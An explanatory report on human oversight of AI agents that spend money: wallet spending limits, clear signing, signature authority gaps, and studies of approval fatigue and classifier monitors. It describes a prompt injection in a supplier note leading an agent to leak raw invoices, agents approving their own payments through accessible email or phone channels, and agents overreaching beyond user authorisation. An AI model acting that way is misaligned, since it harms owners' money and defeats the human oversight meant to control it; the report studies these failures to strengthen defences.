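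A Pact lets the owner consider one plan with its context instead of a long series of isolated payments, and she may read it more carefully. But the plan is only free text for her to read, while Cobo's servers enforce the rules. In Cobo's example, the agent plans to buy ether every Monday at 9 a.m. on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a blockchain program. The rules allow up to $200 per transaction, and the Pact ends after $3,000 or 30 days. Thirty days contain at most five Mondays, so the plan needs no more than $1,000. The Pact allows three times that, and the agent could spend it all in fifteen purchases within an hour on a Tuesday. If the owner agrees to the plan without comparing it with the rules, she authorises more than she intended. A rolling seven-day cap of $200 would bring the rules close to the plan.

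For the agent that makes 200 payments a day, a 30-day Pact would need a budget of $33,300 and would cover 6,000 payments with one approval. But without a daily cap, all $33,300 could leave the wallet within the three days before anybody noticed. The owner could instead approve a separate $1,110 budget for each day's work. She would have only one request a day, and an attacker could take at most $1,110 before needing her approval again. However, the next day's proposal might look just like the last one, so she would have little reason to refuse it.

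### Contract or server

Anyone can inspect a spending rule held in a blockchain contract, and the provider cannot make an exception unless the contract allows it. A rule held on a provider's server depends on the provider to enforce it, as does the owner's approval in Cobo's wallet.

| Rule | Who or what enforces it | What happens to a payment beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe spending limit | A contract | The account's quorum must sign |
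| MetaMask spending limit scopes | A contract | The contract blocks it |
| MetaMask Guard Mode | MetaMask's servers | The owner approves by phone or email |
| Cobo Pact | Cobo's servers | The owner approves it, or the servers refuse it, depending on the rule |

The crypto exchange Coinbase offers wallet rules that its engine checks when software requests a signature. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives each rule only two actions, accept or reject. A developer who wants a person to decide doubtful cases has to build that step separately.

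Servers can apply richer rules than contracts because they can convert token amounts into dollars, simulate a transaction and compare its destination with known scams. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) puts the keys and the rules inside a protected part of the server that has no outside network connection, so an attacker who takes over the agent's machine does not get the keys. Contract limits such as Safe's apply to each token separately, so if an owner allows $200 a day in each of two dollar stablecoins, the agent can spend $400 a day.

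Servers can also stop an agent more quickly. The owner of a Cobo wallet can freeze her agent from a phone. Changing a Safe spending limit takes the same signatures as a payment, and the agent keeps the old allowance until the change goes through. If a co-signer takes a day to respond, the agent may spend another day's allowance. If the allowance is small, that risk seems acceptable in return for a limit that no company can quietly alter.

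An approval request is only as secure as the channel that carries it. MetaMask sends the request to the owner's phone, or emails her a link if she signed in through a browser. An agent with access to her inbox might be able to open the link and approve its own payment.

### How often to ask

Companies that sell automatic spending rules argue that people should set the rules and seldom approve individual payments. PolicyLayer's *Multisig vs Policy Layers* describes a hypothetical agent that makes 1,000 small payments a day from a wallet needing two human signatures. At 30 seconds each, the 2,000 signatures would take more than 16 hours. This is an extreme case. If the agent held one of the two keys, as Safe recommends, people would sign half as often, and requiring approval only above a set amount would remove most of the remaining work. PolicyLayer also says "studies show" that approval rates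 approach 100% as volume increases, but it names none.

PolicyLayer's argument is convincing for the 190 one-dollar payments, because the agent needs its data immediately and no single payment justifies half a minute of anyone's time. It is less convincing for the other ten. PolicyLayer itself recommends human signatures for wallets that make fewer than ten transactions a day, and the owner would get only two requests with a $100 limit, or ten with a $25 limit, just outside that range. Yet PolicyLayer's sample settings involve a person only above $50,000 and allow $500,000 a day without one. The example owner would never see a request, and $1.5 million could leave the wallet in three days if it held that much. The sample code also loads the wallet's private key into the same program that checks PolicyLayer's rules, so an agent that could read the key could pay without checking them.

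Hardware makers instead start by having a person confirm every payment. One Ledger guide calls for "physical confirmation before any action executes". In the example, a person would confirm 200 payments a day, which would take 100 minutes at PolicyLayer's figure of half a minute each. Payments that make up 17% of the value would take up 95 of those minutes. Ledger has a commercial interest in frequent confirmation because it earns money from the handheld devices people would use to confirm payments, and The Block reports that the company is exploring a stock market listing that could value it at more than $4 billion.

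Ledger's own plans are less strict than the slogan. In its *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), the executive Ian Rogers writes that an agent can act freely within rules a person has set on secure hardware, but a person must sign anything outside them. He compares this with the extra check card companies added to online purchases, which asks the cardholder to confirm at the moment of payment. He argues that because an AI model's behaviour is probabilistic, fixed rules should limit it. This is a good argument for keeping the rules out of the model's reach, but it does not settle how strict they should be. Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026) gives the example of a $500 daily limit. A tamper-resistant machine would enforce the limit and send anything above it to the owner. In the example, up to $1,500 could leave unsigned in three days. Without a separate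 approval limit, one of the day's two $300 payments could also go through without her.

Buterin takes a position between these two. In March 2026 he said he would not trust a language model with very large sums, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions*. For high-value payments, he proposed that the AI suggest a plan and that a light client, a small program on the user's own device that checks blockchain data for itself, simulate the result. The user would review the intended action and the simulated outcome before confirming. He would also bypass the websites people normally use to access blockchain services, since attackers can tamper with them. With a $100 approval limit, the example owner would examine two simulations a day. From these she could tell that $300 was going to a certain address, but not whether the computing time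 was worth buying.

Buterin wants both the person and the model to agree to any risky action because they fail in different ways. People are absent-minded and do not study databases of past scams, while models make mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Requiring both to agree helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the agent that wrote the payment also explains it to the owner, a false invoice that misleads the agent may also mislead the owner.

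As a co-founder of Ethereum, Buterin has a general interest in people trusting its wallets, but his advice is cautious. In his April essay, he says it is reasonable to let an agent spend $100 a day without confirmation if the aim is to avoid large losses. That cap would limit the worst-case loss over three days to $300, but the example owner would also get at least 100 approval requests a day, 90 of them for a dollar each. The cap suits a personal wallet that an agent uses occasionally, while the owner of a busier agent would have to raise it or spend much of her day approving database queries.

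## What a human signature commits the wallet to

When a payment reaches a person for approval, she reads a description of it, but her key signs a hash. If the description does not match what the hash covers, she unknowingly authorises something other than what she read.

### Seeing what is signed

Designers of digital signatures call the ideal "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the phrase is wrong as it stands, because a signer never sees the bits she signs, only one of their possible representations. The objection is fair, and it means that a signer depends on the program that produces the representation and on whoever controls that program.

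Blind signing, which means approving a transaction without the device showing its effect in readable form, is the furthest from the ideal. In *Clear Signing*, the Ethereum Foundation's announcement of a standard for readable transactions, Bruikman (2026) says blind signing has contributed to billions in losses, including the theft from the exchange Bybit, whose signers saw false details.

European payment law requires banks and other payment companies to meet part of the ideal. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for strong customer authentication, a check that uses at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The check produces an authentication code that works once. Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The company must make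 the payer aware of the amount and the payee, tie the code to both, accept only a code that matches what she agreed to, and treat the code as invalid if either changes. It must also protect the information on her screen from tampering at every stage.

A signature on a simple blockchain transfer provides this link automatically. For a batch of payments, a signature can be stricter than the law. Article 5 ties the batch's code to the total and the list of payees, so a code for paying one supplier $300 and another $40 could still match if someone swapped the two amounts. A signature over the whole batch would no longer be valid after that change. Wallets do worse on the display duties, which a signature does not fulfil.

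The regulation sets a similar capped limit for payments without strong authentication. A company may skip this step for a remote payment of up to €30, as long as such payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

These rules apply to some stablecoin wallets. The European Banking Authority's *Opinion on the interplay between PSD2 and MiCA* (2025) advises national regulators to require strong authentication when customers access custodial wallets for e-money tokens, which are stablecoins tied to one official currency, or start transfers of them. The law firm William Fry reads the advice as including the related implementing acts, which would make Article 5 apply. The opinion concerns companies that hold or move tokens for clients, so it probably does not cover the research firm's smart account, whose owners hold their own keys. According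 to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on laws to replace the underlying directive, but most of their provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

The regulation also leaves the method open. The EBA explained, in answer to a question about Article 5, that the payer's device does not have to compute the code. A custodian could therefore link the approval to the payment on its own servers, and the owner would still depend on those servers to show her the right payment.

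### From typed fields to readable payments

EIP-712 is an Ethereum standard for signing typed data, a message made of named fields. Suppose an owner pays $300 in USDC with the kind of authorisation that a facilitator submits for her. The fields are the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times, and a nonce, which is a 32-byte number that her wallet chooses and the token contract accepts only once. Leaving out a short fixed prefix, the wallet computes the hash as

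z = H(D ‖ H(T ‖ V))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. V contains the values of the fields, T is a hash of their names and types, and D is a hash that identifies the token contract and the blockchain. The signature is therefore useless for another token, on another blockchain, or for a different type of message that happens to contain the same values.

A wallet has the fields before it hashes them, so it can show them, but they are not always easy to read. USDC amounts are recorded in millionths of a dollar, so $300 may appear as 300000000. Payments from a smart account are harder to read because the destination in the message is the token contract. The supplier's address and the amount are inside a long string of call data, where $300 appears as 11e1a300.

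ERC-7730 is a format for files that wallets use to translate such data. According to *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide on ethereum.org, each file lists the blockchain and address of each contract it applies to, the name of the project behind the contracts, and labels and number formats for each of their functions. With the right file, a wallet can turn the call data into "Send 300 USDC" followed by the supplier's address. For a smart account, the wallet has to translate both the account's own instruction and the token transfer inside it.

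Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023 and later turned it into this standard. The Ethereum Foundation became steward of the registry of files in May 2026. As Bruikman explains, the files accompany transactions but are not part of them. Developers can therefore describe contracts that are already on the blockchain, but the signature does not cover the description. If a file labels the wrong number as the amount, the signer sees that number but authorizes a different amount. A file could also become inaccurate if a contract's administrator upgrades the code at the same address.

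Anyone can contribute a file. Independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy using a framework that the news outlet Unchained identifies as ERC-8176. Each wallet decides whose reviews to trust. The signer relies on reviewers she has never met, but this still seems much better than reading hexadecimal.

### One $300 payment on three devices

When a person logs in with a passkey, the website sends a random value, called a challenge, and the passkey signs it to show that the key's holder is present. For a payment, the challenge is the payment's hash instead of a random value. The prompt normally shows the website's name and asks for a fingerprint or PIN, but it cannot show the amount, because nobody can work out the payment from its hash. The browser also adds the website's address to the signed record, which helps against a fake website but not against a genuine one that an attacker has altered.

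A hardware signer receives the transaction itself and can compute the hash from it. In Ledger's version of clear signing, the device verifies the readable description and shows it on its own screen, without changing the transaction. A phone app can also decode a payment before signing, but it may instead display a summary that a server or the agent sent.

Suppose the agent orders $300 of computing time. An attacker who controls the agent's computer replaces the supplier's payment address with his own and alters the wallet's web page so that it still shows the supplier's name.

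| How the owner approves | What she sees as she approves | Can she see that the address has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey prompt | The website's name and a request for a fingerprint | No |
| Phone app that repeats a summary | "$300 to the computing supplier" | No, if the summary came from the agent's computer |
| Phone app that decodes the payment | $300 and the attacker's address | Yes, unless the attacker also controls the phone |
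| Hardware signer without a description | A hash, or raw call data | Hardly, since the address is at best part of a long string |
| Hardware signer with a description | 300 USDC and the attacker's address | Yes |

Moving the passkey from the computer to her phone would not help, because the payment details would still be on the computer. The hardware signer also loses its advantage without a suitable description, because its trusted display then has nothing readable to show.

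Even an accurately displayed address helps only if the owner knows what it should be. She needs to get the supplier's address from somewhere other than the agent's computer, such as a signed contract or an earlier payment, and compare every character with the one on the screen. An attacker can generate addresses until one has the same first four and last four characters as the supplier's. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which is practical for a computer. A screen that shortens addresses to those eight characters would show the two as identical. Finding out whether people compare even eight characters requires testing approval screens with them.

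A phone is weaker than a hardware signer because it also runs many other programs. For general-purpose devices like phones, Article 9 of the European regulation requires payment companies to use separate secure environments and mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the software or device. A phone is also of little use as a second device if the agent can operate it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that in controlled tests agents have passed approval steps that depended on channels they could access.

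A phone app that decodes what it signs is probably good enough for a $300 payment, as long as the agent cannot access the phone. Requests to change the wallet's owners or lower its quorum are more dangerous and warrant a hardware signer.

### The authority gap

A trusted display can show the owner exactly what she is signing, but she may still misjudge what the signature allows. You and colleagues, in *Signed but Unbound*, give the authority gap a precise definition. They call the terms of a purchase a mandate. It covers the blockchain, token, payer, merchant, exact amount, time window, facilitator, order, and contents of the cart or request. A mandate M permits certain sequences of transactions, and a signature σ makes certain sequences possible. The authority gap is

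possible(σ) \ permitted(M)

which means everything that a holder of the signature could cause and the mandate does not permit. The study sorts violations into nine classes, which can overlap:

- **Payee:** money reaches someone other than the merchant.
- **Single amount:** one transfer exceeds the agreed amount.
- **Total:** several transfers together exceed it.
- **Expiry:** a transfer happens after the deadline.
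- **Submitter:** someone other than the chosen facilitator triggers the payment.
- **Order:** the merchant accepts the payment for a different order at the same price.
- **Chain:** a transfer happens on another blockchain.
- **Leftover authority:** more transfers remain possible after the agreed payment.
- **Revocation:** a transfer happens after the payer has cancelled.

The classes do not cover everything. If an owner approves one ten-dollar payment by granting an allowance of ten dollars, the merchant can take five dollars twice. This breaks none of the nine constraints, even though the owner agreed to a single payment.

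The study compares 12 ways of authorising a payment. An allowance lets a chosen spender take tokens from the payer and send them anywhere, and a permit creates the same allowance from a signature. EIP-3009 is the kind of authorisation the facilitator uses, with one version that anyone can submit and another that only the recipient can. Permit2, a shared contract from the exchange Uniswap, moves tokens for people who have given it a standing approval. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol and the study's own MandateLock send the payment through a separate contract that checks the payment's terms.

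| What the payer authorises | Violations left open | Does the request name the merchant? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact allowance | Payee, expiry, order | No |
| Unlimited allowance | Payee, single amount, total, expiry, order, leftover authority | No |
| Permit | Payee, expiry, order | No |
| EIP-3009, anyone submits | Submitter, order | Yes |
| EIP-3009, recipient submits | Order | Yes |
| Permit2, plain | Payee, order | No |
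| Permit2, recipient fixed | Submitter, order | Yes |
| Permit2, recipient, order and facilitator fixed | None | Yes |
| EIP-3009, anyone submits, terms in the nonce | Submitter | Yes |
| EIP-3009, recipient submits, terms in the nonce | None | Yes |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | None | No |
| MandateLock | None | No |

Cancellation works in all 12 only if it reaches the blockchain before the payment does.

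You and colleagues first derived these results from the contracts' rules, then tested them on local copies of deployed contract code. For each configuration, they generated 300 random mandates and tried one attack from each class. They skipped the chain attack on the two ordinary allowances, where the transaction's own signature fixes the blockchain. That left 106 of the 108 combinations of configuration and attack, or 31,800 trials. Every trial matched the derivation, and all 300 mandates within each combination had the same outcome. They therefore suggest treating the trials as 106 checks of the code, which is sensible but makes the large total less impressive. They also wrote the derivation, the attacks and the scoring.

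"Terms in the nonce" means setting the nonce to a hash of the mandate instead of a random number. The merchant can then recompute the hash from its own quote and tell whether a payment belongs to another order. This change reduced successful order substitutions from 300 out of 300 to none. It does not stop a stranger from submitting the payment, because the token contract still accepts the signature no matter who submits it.

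### Who can use a signed payment

You et al. examined agent payments in 60 short periods between May and November 2026 on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase, and found 26,653 redeemed USDC authorisations. Of these, 98.7% took a path that any holder of the signature could use. Another 0.5% used the Commerce Payments Protocol, the only path in which the study identified both a commitment to the terms and a restriction on who could redeem.

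The harm is probably smaller than one would expect from the percentage, because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount. A stranger who obtains it cannot redirect the money, but he can submit it before the facilitator does, so that the merchant sees a failed payment, or hold it and submit it later. Of the authorisations whose fields the researchers could decode, half had less than five minutes of validity left at redemption, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. A buyer might also use one payment to claim two orders at the same price. In a subset of 2,674 authorisations, 40.1% overlapped in time with another that had the same payer, recipient and amount, so a merchant that checked only those details could not tell them apart.

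The sample measures opportunities for such misuse, not actual cases, and provides little evidence about payments that people approve. The median decoded payment was $0.0055, and 99% were below a dollar. Few owners would review payments this small, so they show how payment software uses signatures without human review.

### A remedy that hides the merchant

You et al. propose that wallets put the hash of the terms in the nonce and that facilitators redeem payments through a contract such as MandateLock. When the facilitator submits a payment, MandateLock checks the token, the submitter and the time. It recomputes the hash from the submitted terms, collects exactly the signed amount from the payer, and forwards it to the merchant in the same transaction. If any step fails, no money moves.

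In 12,000 attempts on the deployed USDC code, MandateLock rejected all 10,800 mandates with an altered term. Of the 1,200 unaltered mandates, it accepted the 233 that the right submitter sent at the right time. MandateLock uses 25% more gas than a transfer that only the recipient can submit. At November 2026 prices, that adds $0.00018, which is negligible for a $300 payment but about 3% of the median payment in the sample.

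The researchers also prove that MandateLock closes the gap, with negligible exceptions, under four assumptions:

1. The token contract behaves as specified. USDC's administrator can upgrade its contract, so this holds only for the current version.
2. The payer uses an ordinary one-key account, and nobody can forge her signature.
3. Nobody can find two different mandates with the same hash.
4. Her wallet signs only for a mandate she has approved, after checking the network and the token and working out the amount and the nonce from that mandate.

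The second assumption excludes smart accounts, so the proof does not cover the research firm's 2-of-3 wallet. A smart account's security may also depend on its own code.

The fourth assumption is hard for a wallet to meet, because the remedy makes an ordinary approval screen less informative. The separate contract collects the money, so its address replaces the merchant's in the recipient field. You et al. tested this in version 13.33.0 of MetaMask's browser wallet. The screen showed the merchant's address for a direct payment and the contract's address for a payment through MandateLock. When they changed only the order, the nonce was the only thing on the screen that changed. They tested one version of one wallet on a local network. However, they also prove that the substitution is unavoidable with EIP-3009 if a facilitator submits the payment, nobody else may submit it, and the merchant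 has an ordinary account.

An owner who checks the recipient against her supplier's address would therefore reject the safer payment. She could learn to accept the unfamiliar address, but that habit might help a thief. The fixed Permit2 configuration names the merchant and prevents all nine violations, but it requires a standing approval of the Permit2 contract, which phishing attacks exploit. You et al. recommend that wallets recompute the hash from the mandate and display the merchant, amount, order and facilitator. Until a wallet does this, the owner must choose between a signature that enforces more of the terms and a screen that names the merchant.

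### Correct fields, too much authority

A companion paper by the same researchers, *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), examines signatures whose visible details are all correct. In one example, a buyer wants to pay a coffee merchant up to $25 by Friday. Her agent asks her wallet to sign a permit with the merchant's address, $25, the right token and blockchain, and Friday as the deadline. But Friday is only the last day to submit the permit. Once someone submits it, the merchant has an allowance that never expires, and anyone who later steals the merchant's key can send the $25 to any address. In one test, an attacker used a permit for 285.09 USDC to take the full amount 30 days after the buyer's mandate had expired.

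The researchers generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds and ran 62,979 programs to test what an attacker could do with them. In 1,680 cases, the attacker could make a transfer outside the mandate. Of these, 265 passed two checks, one of the displayed fields and expiry date and one of the addresses against an approved list. Simulating the intended payment missed 840, because a simulation shows only one use of a signature and another use may be the dangerous one. Submitting a permit, for instance, changes no balances. This limits the protection owners would get from Buterin's proposal that they review a simulated outcome before confirming.

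The paper derives a requirement for mandates that name the possible payees, a maximum total and a deadline. A signature can comply with such a mandate only if the signed fields or trusted contract code fix who receives the money, how much can leave in total, and when it can move. Ordinary allowances and permits fail this requirement whatever values their fields contain, except those that only let Permit2 act on further signatures.

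An ordinary signed transfer has no expiry date, so an agent that holds one can submit it weeks later, unless the payer has since used its sequence number for another transaction. A co-signer's signature on a Safe transaction works in much the same way. If she approves a payment on Monday and the order falls through on Tuesday, the agent may still be able to submit it on Friday. To prevent this, she needs to cancel the transaction on the blockchain rather than just tell the agent to forget it.

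Closure, a checker built by You and colleagues, works out everything a signature could allow and compares it with the mandate before the wallet signs. It accepted none of the 1,680 faulty objects and rejected none of the other 450, typically within 12 microseconds. The researchers designed the checker, the objects and most of the attacks. However, a separate testing tool that composed its own attacks also found no violation among the objects Closure accepted in a smaller sample. The researchers chose which faults to include, so the results do not indicate how often real agents ask for such signatures.

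They also recommend that wallets display the authority a signature grants instead of the fields of the signed message. An accurate description of the coffee permit would be "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". A person who read that would have a much better reason to refuse than one who saw the right merchant and amount and Friday's date.

Closure can compare a request only with a mandate the wallet already has. The buyer must approve that mandate on a screen the agent cannot alter, and the wallet must look up the merchant's address in a registry it trusts. If the agent supplied the address for both the mandate and the payment, the two would match even if the address belonged to a thief.

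## What experiments and usage records show about human approval

An accurate description on a trusted screen protects a wallet only if the owner reads it and is willing to refuse. The catch rate measures this as the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses. Catch rates may fall because of approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully as more of them pile up. Most measurements come from coding agents, which write software and ask permission to run commands, so the results apply to wallets only by analogy.

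### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

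Just 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937, or 89%. The company reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
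|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Buterin proposes that a person and a model should both have to agree to a risky action. In this experiment, such a rule would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The two did not err independently. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a human check was most needed. A person might add more when the decision depends on something only she knows, such as whether her firm ordered any computing time.

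Testers caught the dangerous prompt about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far. However, Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Many of the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

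Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was letting the classifier replace most prompts. The testers were working on somebody else's files, not guarding their own money. Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

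Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might, for instance, treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The same mistake in a wallet would let an agent repeat a payment because the owner had approved the last one.

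Anthropic calls the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and its later announcement still advises people to personally review changes to these systems. The experiment measured how paid testers behave when prompts keep interrupting their work. It did not test how well people review when checking is their whole job and they have a reason to care about the result.

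### What people do in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real projects. This figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests probably are harmless. Its earlier post put the approval rate at 93%, but the two counts may have used different methods.

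Claude's plans, which set out how it intends to do a task before it starts, offer a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of them, so they evidently don't approve everything the software shows them. But a user may reject a sensible plan because she prefers another approach, and she loses little by doing so because the work has not begun. The figure gives some support to approving a whole task in advance, as Cobo's Pact does, since people seem to consider plans before approving them. It does not show that they would notice a spending rule that allows three times what the plan needs.

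Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

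Wallet owners can similarly avoid repeated approval requests by raising the approval limit, enlarging an allowance or signing an unlimited permission to take tokens. Each change needs only one approval, and every later payment within the new terms goes through without one. A wallet that requests approval too often may therefore end up with less human review than one that requested it rarely from the start.

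*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws that could lead to this. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the request. These figures add up to 111, so six reports must involve both. People rarely post about prompts that worked, so the counts show how review fails but not how often.

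Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier made the decisions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

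Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

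In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If people can save their attention for dangerous requests, a high approval rate for the rest does little harm. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do this, although the one harmful command in their test was clearly dangerous. The testers and the survey respondents were different people in different settings, but self-reports of careful reading still deserve some suspicion. Salerno and colleagues suggest similar caution about the share who admit to growing careless.

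### Rules that people write for themselves

If people tire of deciding case by case, they might do better to set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a $35 ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the participant's request, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond it. Two of those seven were purchases, $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

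One group decided on every action. In another, an AI model let through eight actions that it judged to fit the request and sent the other ten to the participant. People in the last group first wrote four rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

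| | Person decides everything | Model screens first | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

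The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, their catch rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the screening model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules mostly failed because they left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. An approval limit is also an "ask first" rule, so its value depends on how the owner responds to each request. A hard limit refuses a payment without needing the owner's attention at the time, but it can also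 block legitimate work. The "never" rules in the study blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones.

The results for the screening model suggest that sending people fewer, better-chosen requests may not solve the problem. Participants knew that the model asked them only when it was unsure. Seven of the ten requests they received were overreach actions that they should have refused, and these included every overreach action in the test. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions.

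Some of those approvals may reflect a change of mind, since a traveller might welcome the insurance once somebody suggests it, though she would not want to pay a thief. But Yan had asked participants before the task what they would allow, and those who wrote rules later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. People in all three groups also reported feeling in control, and ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, so an owner's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has it.

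The study does not show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that the rules had already dealt with the worst cases. Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more only for the group that wrote rules. Even among the randomly assigned participants, though, that group blocked less. The study lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money.

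Its catch rate for people who decided everything is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, probably because the participants read short descriptions in everyday language instead of commands, had no other work to do, and saw a set of actions in which more than a third deserved refusal. This suggests that the 13.6% depends heavily on the screen and the setting, not only on the reviewers.

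### Four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed the screen and kept the task the same. They studied requests that look harmless alone but are wrong because of what happened earlier. In their example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

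The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each volunteer one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, six about harmful requests and six about harmless ones, for 960 in total.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
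| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved 66 of the 120 harmful requests with the short description and 29 with the fullest screen. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 31 percentage points between the two, and refusals of harmless ones rose by six, so the fuller screens did not simply make volunteers suspicious of everything.

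Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, since approvals of harmful requests fell from 39 to 29 when it was added to a screen with the same facts. After adjustment, approvals were 7.9 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, users of each of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

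Refusing harmless requests would matter more in practice than in the study, where half of the requests were harmful. Suppose one of 1,000 payment requests is fraudulent and the owner performs as the volunteers did with the fullest screen. She would have about a 76% chance of stopping the fraudulent payment but would also refuse about 142 genuine ones. With the short description, she would have a 45% chance of stopping it and would refuse about 83 genuine ones. After refusing that many genuine payments, she would soon learn to refuse fewer, and she might then miss more fraudulent ones.

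### Habituation or justified trust

A person may approve more of an agent's work over time because she has stopped checking it, or because the agent has earned her trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both in public records of code review, in which a developer reads a proposed change to a program and then approves it, requests changes or only comments. They studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents.

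Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments per review fell 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

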